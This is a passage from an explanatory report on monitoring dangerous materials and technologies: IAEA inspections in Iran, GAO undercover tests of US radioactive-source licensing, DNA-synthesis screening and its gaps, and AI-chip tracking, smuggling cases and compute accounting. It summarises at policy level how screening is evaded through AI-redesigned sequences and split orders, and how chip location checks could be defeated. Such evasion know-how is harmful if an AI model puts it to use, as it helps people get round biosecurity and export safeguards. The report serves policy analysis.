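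The smaller amount causes most of the concern. Iran had enriched it to as much as 60 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent. If all of it is at 60 per cent, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This is why people often say Iran has enough for ten bombs if it enriches the uranium further. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has stressed that this doesn't mean Iran has a bomb. The conversion times of a few weeks also don't fit Iran well, because they assume that working facilities are ready. In February 2026, ThePrint reported that the agency and Western governments believed most of the 60 per cent material had survived the bombing. Diplomats said that much of it had been in tunnels at Isfahan.

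Iran has also declared a new enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that Iran notified the agency of the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Diplomats suspect that the plant is somewhere in the tunnels, but the agency has not confirmed its location and doesn't know whether it holds any nuclear material.

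Inspectors regained some access for a while after Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on steps towards resuming inspections. By November, they had visited some of the 13 facilities that the attacks had spared but none of the seven that had been hit, according to Ynetnews' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*. European governments had triggered the return of UN sanctions, and in November the agency's board passed a resolution criticising Iran. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran then formally declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

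A second war began on 28 February 2026, and accounts of its effect on the nuclear sites differ. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, drawing on the AFP news agency, states that the new fighting hit nuclear facilities too. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* reports no major strikes on them since 2025. Both accounts could be true if the later strikes were small.

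Since February, inspectors in Iran have visited only the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent. In June the agency could provide no information on the "size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium, AP reported in *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations, the first such referral in 20 years.

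The agency's report of 13 November 2026 shows no improvement. Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", which is different from finding that Iran has diverted uranium. In October he had said there was no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding its damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. But by the November report, inspectors had gone 17 months without their monthly check of the highly enriched uranium.

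Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. At the board meeting that followed, Iran, Russia and China said inspectors could fully return only if the attacks and threats ended and there were credible guarantees against new ones. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no government can suspend a safeguards agreement by itself. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* describes both positions. The four governments also cite Grossi's view that no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors out of the damaged sites.

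Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings in the past 18 months. That doesn't show that anyone used inspectors' data to choose targets, and Iran has an obvious interest in blaming the inspectors. But verification produces maps, quantities and dates that an attacker would want. In November the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran objected that the reward could tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi wrote to assure it that they would try to protect confidential information. A government that expects inspection reports to help its enemies choose targets has a reason to keep inspectors out, even if it has nothing to hide.

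Nuclear accounting partly succeeded in Iran. Before the war, outsiders knew the size of Iran's uranium stock to a fraction of a kilogram, and the agency has been open about what it no longer knows. But early detection is useful only if someone can respond to it. The agency can ask for access, report a refusal and refer a country to the Security Council. It has now done all three, and its inspectors still haven't returned to the bombed sites.

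### The undercover tests of American licences

Radioactive sources pose a smaller danger than bomb material, and governments control them mainly through licences. Hospitals use them to treat cancer, and companies use them to sterilise medical instruments. The sources cannot fuel a nuclear bomb, but someone could scatter them with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". In the United States, buyers need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that issues licences under an agreement with it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested the system undercover three times.

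GAO's *Nuclear Security* summarises the result of the first test, which GAO reported in 2007. Investigators used invented companies to obtain a real licence, then altered it and secured agreements to buy devices that together held a dangerous quantity of material. The NRC suspended its licensing programme while it made corrections. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the NRC also stopped presuming that applicants were honest.

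GAO tried again in the first half of 2015, applying three times for "category 3" sources, which are in the middle of a five-step scale where category 1 is the most dangerous. Regulators refused two of the applications. The third succeeded because, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor, an official accepted the company's assurances without examining important parts of its story. Screening had apparently improved since 2007, but three applications are too few to show by how much.

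In the third investigation, which began in 2020, GAO used invented companies and forged licences to buy a category 3 quantity of material from two American suppliers. It refused the deliveries, which went back to the suppliers. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) recommended that suppliers check every category 3 licence with the regulator before selling, as they already do for more dangerous quantities, and that the NRC make licences harder to forge.

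Neither repair was complete by March 2026. The NRC had drafted a rule requiring the checks, but in March 2024 its commissioners could not reach a decision and the rule lapsed. The commission had also postponed the new security features so it could work on its licence-verification system, and expected to finish them in early 2027.

The delay partly reflects a disagreement about what counts as serious harm. GAO emphasises that a dirty bomb made with a category 3 quantity could cause billions of dollars in economic and social costs, even if the radiation killed few people. The NRC gives most weight to prompt deaths and direct injuries from radiation, and told The Washington Times (2024) that its current rules were adequate for every category. The missing check may not be worth much effort by the NRC's measure, but it plainly is by GAO's. It would also be far less intrusive than the changes that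 followed Iraq, since a supplier would only have to ask the regulator whether a customer's licence was real.

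## Can biological threats be monitored through labs and DNA orders?

The United States licenses laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens, and many DNA suppliers screen their orders. Both measures make a biological weapon harder to acquire, but neither can account for dangerous material the way nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. A firm that sells radioactive sources can ask a regulator whether its customer holds a licence, but most buyers of synthetic DNA have no licence to check because ordinary biology doesn't require one.

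### Why pathogens are hard to count

Nuclear accounting works because uranium does not multiply, whereas bacteria divide and viruses replicate inside the cells they infect. Someone could therefore take a trace of a culture from a freezer and leave every vial in its place. An inventory would not reveal the theft, and the amount taken would be a poor guide to how much the thief might have a month later. For the same reason, biology has no equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity.

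Many pathogens also live outside laboratories. Anthrax bacteria survive in soil, and hospitals find dangerous microbes in their patients. The equipment for growing pathogens is common too, since vaccine plants, breweries and universities all use fermenters or incubators. A swab that picks up anthrax in a vaccine laboratory may show only that the laboratory works on anthrax vaccine.

Even professionals lose track of these organisms. The US Defense Department spent years shipping live anthrax to laboratories in several states and abroad, mistakenly believing it had killed the bacteria, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. The article also notes that unlicensed biological laboratories have operated in the United States until someone discovered them by accident.

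Information is even harder to control, because researchers have published the genomes of many pathogens and no government can recall them. Scientists have known for more than 20 years that they can rebuild viruses from synthetic DNA, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. But a person with a genome on a computer still has to turn it into molecules, and most people who want long stretches of DNA buy them from a company. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* therefore calls these companies one of the few chokepoints between knowing how to make a pathogen and being able to make one.

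No international inspectorate monitors labs or DNA orders. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons, but its members have never agreed on a way to verify compliance. National regulators and the companies that sell synthetic DNA do most of the monitoring.

### The Select Agent Program

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, the main American licensing system for pathogens. It covers several dozen viruses, bacteria, fungi and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops, including Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin.

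A laboratory must register before it possesses, uses or transfers anything on the list. It must name an official responsible for compliance, write security and safety plans, keep an inventory, record who enters the area, and accept inspections. It needs approval before it sends a listed agent to another laboratory, and it must report any theft, loss or release. The FBI vets everyone who will have access. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, must meet extra security requirements.

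The exemptions keep the system from covering ordinary medicine. A hospital laboratory that finds a listed microbe in a patient's sample does not need to register if it reports the finding and promptly destroys the sample or transfers it to a registered laboratory. The rules also exclude organisms in their natural environment, some weakened strains, and small amounts of toxins. They cover genetic material that can by itself produce an infectious form of a listed virus, but not most fragments of a listed organism's genome.

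A list is easy to apply because a laboratory either has the organism or doesn't, but it can miss a serious threat. The virus that causes covid-19 was not on the list even at the height of the pandemic, and listing it would have burdened thousands of laboratories that were running tests or developing vaccines. A separate American policy on high-risk research, issued in 2026, regulates experiments based on their potential consequences instead of a limited list of pathogens, according to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. That covers more, but somebody has to predict the consequences.

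Licensing also does little to stop a person who already has legitimate access. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI concluded that the spores came from a flask at a US Army laboratory and that a scientist there had sent them. A National Academies panel later found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask but not conclusive. If the FBI was right, screening DNA orders would not have prevented the attack, and an accurate count of flasks might not have either.

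### How a supplier screens an order

Companies began screening DNA synthesis orders as a form of self-regulation. In 2009, several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol, which they updated in 2017 (The Scientist, *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*). The US government published its first voluntary guidance in 2010.

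A DNA order is text written in four letters, each standing for a chemical unit called a nucleotide. Software compares the text with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Under the 2024 US framework, suppliers were to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides in an order, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. If a stretch matches something dangerous, the software flags it as a "sequence of concern".

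Many flags are false alarms. Dangerous and harmless bacteria share many genes, since both need to copy their DNA and build cell walls. The anthrax bacterium is closely related to one that farmers spray on crops as an insecticide. A match may therefore show only that the ordered DNA is found in a pathogen's family. Checking shorter stretches of DNA catches smaller pieces of a dangerous genome, but a short piece is also more likely to occur in a harmless relative. The 2024 framework let suppliers exempt sequences that matched but posed no known risk.

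The supplier also checks the customer. The US health department, HHS, recommends in its companion guide to the 2023 guidance that suppliers verify a customer's legitimacy when an order contains a sequence of concern, or when the customer wants to buy certain machines that make DNA. A supplier might check whether the customer works at the institution named on the form, and whether that institution does this kind of research.

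In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who works at a company that sells synthetic DNA, explains that the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make a flagged sequence. He says the process is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue.

The cost comes from reviewing flagged orders. If a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 1 per cent of them, and each flag takes a day to resolve, the company needs four or five full-time reviewers. Those reviewers may never see an order from a bioterrorist. If more sensitive software flagged 3 per cent, the company would need about 14 reviewers. A company that pays for its own reviewers therefore has a reason to prefer the less sensitive setting, particularly if its competitors don't screen at all.

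If the reviewer isn't satisfied, the supplier can refuse the order, report it to the authorities, or both. Reporting matters because a customer refused by one company can try another. The last step is to keep records, which can help investigators trace a sequence after an outbreak or notice a pattern across orders that looked innocent separately. The records may also hold trade secrets, since each one links a named customer to a particular sequence. In June 2026, technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed an open letter asking Congress to require both screening and records.

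### Sequences that resemble nothing on the list

Comparison works when a threat resembles something in the database. Gammack points out that it becomes less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence and keep its dangerous function. In its guidance, HHS (2023) had already asked for ways to identify sequences designed to evade the lists, and sequences with no close match in GenBank, the main public library of genetic data.

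A team led by Microsoft scientists measured this weakness in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI design tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, and ran the matching DNA sequences through four screening programs. The weakest program missed more than three-quarters of the sequences. The researchers reported the problem to the programs' makers, who wrote fixes. The programs then detected an average of about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to have kept their function.

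The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second covers only the likeliest designs and averages across programs. The study was also done entirely on computers. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the researchers did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous, and that the companies released their fixes before the paper appeared. But 3 per cent of a large number of designs is still a lot, and a fix protects only the suppliers that install it. The article's main recommendation, that somebody should pay for regular updates and check that suppliers use them, seems right.

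Screening could go further and check what a sequence does instead of what it resembles. The 2024 framework scheduled a change of this kind for 13 October 2026. Eleven days before the deadline, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised for making the standard workable.

The delay is easier to understand given that biologists often cannot predict a protein's function from its sequence, even for proteins found in nature. A supplier that treats every unfamiliar sequence as suspicious will hold up protein designers, whose work depends on ordering new sequences. If it lets all of them through, it leaves a gap in screening that grows as design tools improve. In August 2026, *Science* published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, but suppliers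 will probably receive more orders for sequences without a close natural relative.

### How one supplier can undo the work of the others

In the most worrying test of screening, reported in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) placed disguised orders with 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval. They ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, and 36 suppliers shipped them. The researchers did not make the virus.

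A 5 per cent success rate is terrible, but the test was limited. It used one virus and measured how suppliers coped with deliberate deception, so it is weak evidence of how they would handle a careless request. The suppliers broke no law, because the Select Agent rules cover the reconstructed 1918 virus but did not forbid the sale of those fragments. So the test exposed a gap in the law as well as poor screening.

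The American policy of November 2026 lowers the screening threshold from 200 nucleotides to 50 and assigns the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test screening programs and suppliers with mock attacks. Esvelt welcomed the policy because it would make misuse harder, but he still sees gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*. Orders below the threshold can go unscreened, and a company sees only its own orders, so a purchase spread over several companies may not worry any of them.

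One remedy for split orders is to let suppliers compare suspicious orders, but suppliers are competitors, and their customers expect secrecy. *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, a report written under the Biden administration's AI order, treats how to detect split orders and how to pass suspicions to the police as research questions. Encrypted screening might let suppliers compare orders without exposing them. Another remedy is to screen shorter pieces. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for Sentinel Bio, which funds such work. They now regard screening at the length of whole genes as insufficient by itself, because techniques for assembling genomes from short pieces have improved.

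Sentinel's targets for 2030 help show why reporting matters. It wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose, for simplicity, that exactly 80 per cent screen and that nine in ten of those would catch a particular order. Then 72 per cent of all suppliers would catch it. A person who tried two suppliers at random would have a 48 per cent chance of finding at least one that let the order through, but a 92 per cent chance of being caught by at least one.

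If suppliers only refuse suspicious orders, the 48 per cent figure matters, and it rises with each further attempt. If they also report each alarm and somebody follows it up quickly, the 92 per cent figure matters too. The calculation assumes that the buyer chooses suppliers at random, but a buyer who knew which companies don't screen would order only from them. Sentinel therefore also calls for making it hard for bad actors to tell who screens.

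Reaching 80 per cent would take more than American rules. About 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many suppliers elsewhere, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that the United States could spread screening by requiring foreign companies to meet American standards if they want American customers. This might work for companies that export, but it would give suppliers with only local customers no reason to change.

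### Which duties are binding

American policy on screening DNA orders has been unsettled for two years. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released a framework that made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, with a deadline that summer. The replacement arrived 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. Earlier that year, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) had called the path forward uncertain.

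The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a NIST-verified screening service, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out these duties and describes them as a clear improvement on the 2024 framework, which relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The verified screening services will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

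An institution that violates the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But the rules take effect in stages and will not be fully in force until October 2027. At the end of November 2026, CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* was still advising research organisations to prepare for upcoming purchasing deadlines.

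Private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal money can still buy from any supplier, and a supplier that sells only to them does not have to screen. A later administration can also revise the policy, and NIST's duties depend on funding that Congress may not provide. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the money would arrive in time for the amount of work NIST has to do.

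Only Congress can close most of this gap. ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) asked Congress for clearer authority to regulate DNA synthesis, possibly under the statutes that already support the Select Agent Program. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. The bill would also set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI hopes their sponsors will combine them into one bill that passes early in the next Congress.

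Companies that already screen DNA orders have mostly welcomed the prospect of a universal rule. Gammack calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system" in which a provider that skips screening may win the order. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since the rule would impose the same costs on his rivals, but he may still be right about the incentive to skip screening.

The UK published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and buyers in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require screening in the EU, but the European Parliament and the member states must adopt it before it becomes law.

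| Rule | Who it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Select Agent rules | US laboratories that hold listed pathogens or toxins | Binding |
| US national policy, November 2026 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Binding in stages, fully from October 2027 |
| HHS guidance, 2023 | US suppliers, machine makers and customers | Voluntary |
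| Consortium protocol | Member companies | Voluntary |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | US suppliers, whoever their customers are | Bills before Congress |
| UK guidance, 2024 | UK suppliers and users | Voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act | Suppliers in the EU | Proposal |

For most of the world's DNA orders, then, no screening law is yet in force.

### Machines that make DNA on the bench

Benchtop synthesisers complicate all of these rules because they let laboratories make their own DNA instead of buying it from companies. The machines save researchers days of waiting, but they move synthesis from a few suppliers that a regulator can inspect to many devices in private rooms. According to IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, new chemistry and automation could make future machines far more capable and easier to obtain than today's.

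A government can control such a machine when it is sold, while it runs, or through its supplies. The 2024 framework concentrated on the sale. It asked manufacturers to verify customers and their institutions and to track machines that change owners, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The 2026 policy goes further by requiring any new machine that a federally funded laboratory buys to refuse jobs that a verified screening service has not authorised. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

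Some laboratories reasonably keep their equipment off the internet to protect trade secrets or guard against hackers, which they couldn't do if a machine had to send each sequence elsewhere for approval. IFP argues that modern cryptography could allow central screening even of machines with no network connection. It also proposes a security certificate for the devices, since screening rules inside a machine are reliable only if the machine resists tampering.

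The bigger gap is the machines that laboratories already own. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins observed that the policy covers only new machines, and that many older ones remain in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but doesn't require it. Monrad and colleagues call securing these devices necessary for their 2030 targets, yet as far as they can tell, nobody works on it full-time. Gronvall also thinks screening is only one of the measures worth funding, along with vaccines and hospital preparedness.

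Restricting reagent sales may be the best way to control the use of older synthesisers. The machines use up chemical reagents, and some models run only on the manufacturer's own. Under the Johns Hopkins guidance, manufacturers would sell such reagents only to legitimate users, even if nobody had checked those users when they first acquired the machine. That would restore something like the old control point, with a few sellers and repeated purchases. It would fail for any machine that can run on standard chemicals, because general suppliers sell those to thousands of ordinary buyers.

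## Can AI be monitored through chips and data centres?

Outsiders could probably find most of the sites where a company or government might train one of the most capable AI models. It is much harder to check what the chips there are computing, and most of the tools for this exist only as designs or prototypes. Checking how people use a finished model is harder still, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original.

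### Why chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled staff and compute, the processing power that trains and runs a model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and staff can take their knowledge elsewhere. But the chips that supply compute are physical objects, and each can do only a limited number of operations a day. Someone who knows how many chips a project has can therefore estimate how large a model it could train by a given date.

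The best chips also come through a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) says that the world's supply of AI chips comes from a few dozen highly advanced factories. These factories are so large, expensive and fragile that a government would struggle to build one in secret.

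Training sites are conspicuous too. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40 per cent of its peak speed. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in some American laws, takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. With cooling, those chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, enough for more than 35,000 American homes. A developer using newer chips would need fewer of them and less electricity, but would still need an industrial site. Most such sites do ordinary commercial work, so investigators who found one would still have to establish what it was being used for.

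### Following a chip from the factory

The record could begin at the factory, where inspectors could count the chips and check that they match an approved design. Modern AI chips can prove their identity by signing a message with a secret key stored inside them. A registry could therefore list every chip under an identity that is hard to forge, along with its owner and location. Each sale would require a new entry. This would give chips a *chain of custody*, an unbroken record of who has held them.

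Under American export controls, neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department had a reliable way of knowing who held a chip after export, according to Burga's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a summary of a 2025 working paper. Exporters checked the buyer's name against a blacklist, but a smuggler can set up a new company online within days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list.

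Prosecutors in recent cases have described how export paperwork can fail to show where chips end up. In October 2026 American authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. Prosecutors say he told manufacturers that the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, where the servers could be sent without an export licence, and then had freight companies send them on to China. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, worth about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur, but a co-conspirator soon told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

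If the whole $300 million had been spent on similar eight-chip servers, it would have bought about 8,500 chips. They could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in EU law, in about five weeks. Lui's shipments included older chips and may have gone to several buyers, so this is only a guide to scale. But it suggests that one smuggling ring could supply enough chips for a training run of that size.

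Another case raises doubts about inspection. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with diverting at least $510 million of servers to China. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the FBI's claim that they staged bogus equipment so that inventories would pass an audit. The executive has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. If the allegation is true, counting boxes failed to expose the diversion. An auditor who required each server to sign a message with its chips' keys would have detected the dummies, which have no keys.

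Smugglers may also have help from people inside the industry. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over the sale of 130 advanced servers to Chinese customers and described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure (China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026)).

Nobody knows how much smuggling these cases represent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. By October 2026 the company was calling the known amount insignificant beside the computing power China already has, but the known amount is only a minimum. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months. A server with Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $1 million on China's grey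 market, nearly double the American list price, according to The Next Web (2026). So the controls make chips scarcer in China, but a buyer with enough money can still get them.

### Finding the large clusters

A location check can test whether a chip is still in the country where its owner says it is. A server in a known place, say Kuala Lumpur, sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so each millisecond between message and reply allows for a distance of at most 100 km:

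maximum distance in km = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a server in 3 milliseconds, it is within 300 km of that server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply over fibre. Networks take detours and add delays, so a chip usually looks farther away than it is. A smuggler therefore can't pass the check by slowing the signal, although an honest owner with a slow connection may fail it. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further, as Transformer and El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) explain.

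The method reveals very little else. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, also by Burga, puts its precision at tens to hundreds of miles and says it transmits no private data. That precision is coarse enough to protect a customer's secrets but may be too coarse near a border.

A smuggler can defeat the check by unplugging the chip. This draws attention to the chip, but chips also go offline for repairs and maintenance. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips are offline for these reasons, someone has to account for 1,000 chips. A more capable opponent could extract a chip's secret key and have another machine reply from the approved country. Burga thinks only a hostile government with physical access to the chips could feasibly do this for thousands of them.

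Experts disagree about whether location checks are ready, partly because they have different opponents in mind. Burga, who is mainly concerned with smugglers, says regulators could introduce the checks with little delay, using functions that advanced chips already have. Barnett and colleagues give location tracking through secure hardware their lowest readiness rating, meaning that it lacks even a working prototype. They want technology for enforcing a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development. Governments would have strong reasons to cheat on such a halt, so a check that is good enough to catch smugglers could be useless for enforcing it.

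Physical inspection needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments allowed it. Inspectors would learn more than they would from a location check, including a site's layout and exact size, but they would not have to read any code.

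Satellite images and electricity records could help find undeclared data centres. The images can show construction and cooling equipment, and the records show how much power a site draws. Neither reveals whether the computers inside are training a model or answering customers' questions, and a data centre can be hard to tell from other industrial buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper not yet formally peer-reviewed, treats satellite images as a supplement to more reliable methods. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres, because many smaller sites can increasingly work together as one. Images and electricity records can still help check the registry, since a site that draws 45 megawatts and reports no chips warrants an inspection.

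### The Chip Security Act

In spring 2025 US Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he wanted rules for tracking exported chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which grew out of that plan and which he co-sponsored that May, covers only the tracking.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That version did not require companies to use location technology or build in a remote off switch, and it let some existing business practices count as security measures, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. Companies could comply through location checks, site inspections or sworn statements. Sworn statements look like the weakest option, since the alleged smuggling schemes already relied on false documents.

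The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the requirements as untested and possibly unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports both positions and a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, that signal-based checks were the cheapest option. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, complains that the industry wants proof on a global scale before anyone may deploy the technology, which only deployment could supply. The complaint is fair, but a trial with a few large customers could have supplied some of the evidence.

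Nvidia now seems to be running something like that trial. On 30 November 2026 it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of those Nvidia has sold, and the company will also check some sites after delivery (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

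The announcement followed weeks of political pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that American authorities are investigating for possible smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final version of the annual defence bill, along with measures on chip sales and chipmaking equipment. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the changes to the bills were minimal, but Congress still has to pass the package.

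Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. A company in Shanghai can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without moving any hardware. In November the Commerce Department therefore introduced a rule requiring licences for data centres anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of AI computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*). Enforcing the rule will depend partly on cloud companies knowing who their customers are.

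All of these measures are meant to keep chips away from certain countries. But in July 2026 the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. To use such tools, a government would have to know what chips are doing, including those in its own country.

### Checking a training run against a rule

Several laws already impose duties on AI developers based on how much compute they use to train a model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January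 2027. A US executive order also required reports above that threshold until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The threshold exempts most developers, and a company can estimate its total before training begins. But these laws generally rely on developers to calculate their own totals. Rival governments that agreed to limit training would want a way to check each other's figures.

Scher and Thiergart describe an approach called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of every job its chips have done, and inspectors verify enough of the entries to show that the remaining chip time is too little for a forbidden run. A limit of 10²⁵ operations, for example, is about 290,000 chip-days on H100s. A site with 10,000 chips has 900,000 chip-days available over 90 days, so inspectors must account for at least 68 per cent of them, rising to about 97 per cent at a site with 100,000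 chips.

A small percentage error could hide a violation, as it could at a large plutonium plant. Inspectors would also need a safety margin in case the unexplained chips ran more efficiently than expected, and they would have to add up the gaps across sites that might be working together.

Verifying the entries is the hardest part. Inspectors could re-run part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results, but no such data centre exists. Power meters could show how hard the chips are working, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that this alone would reliably separate training from other work if the operator tried to disguise it.

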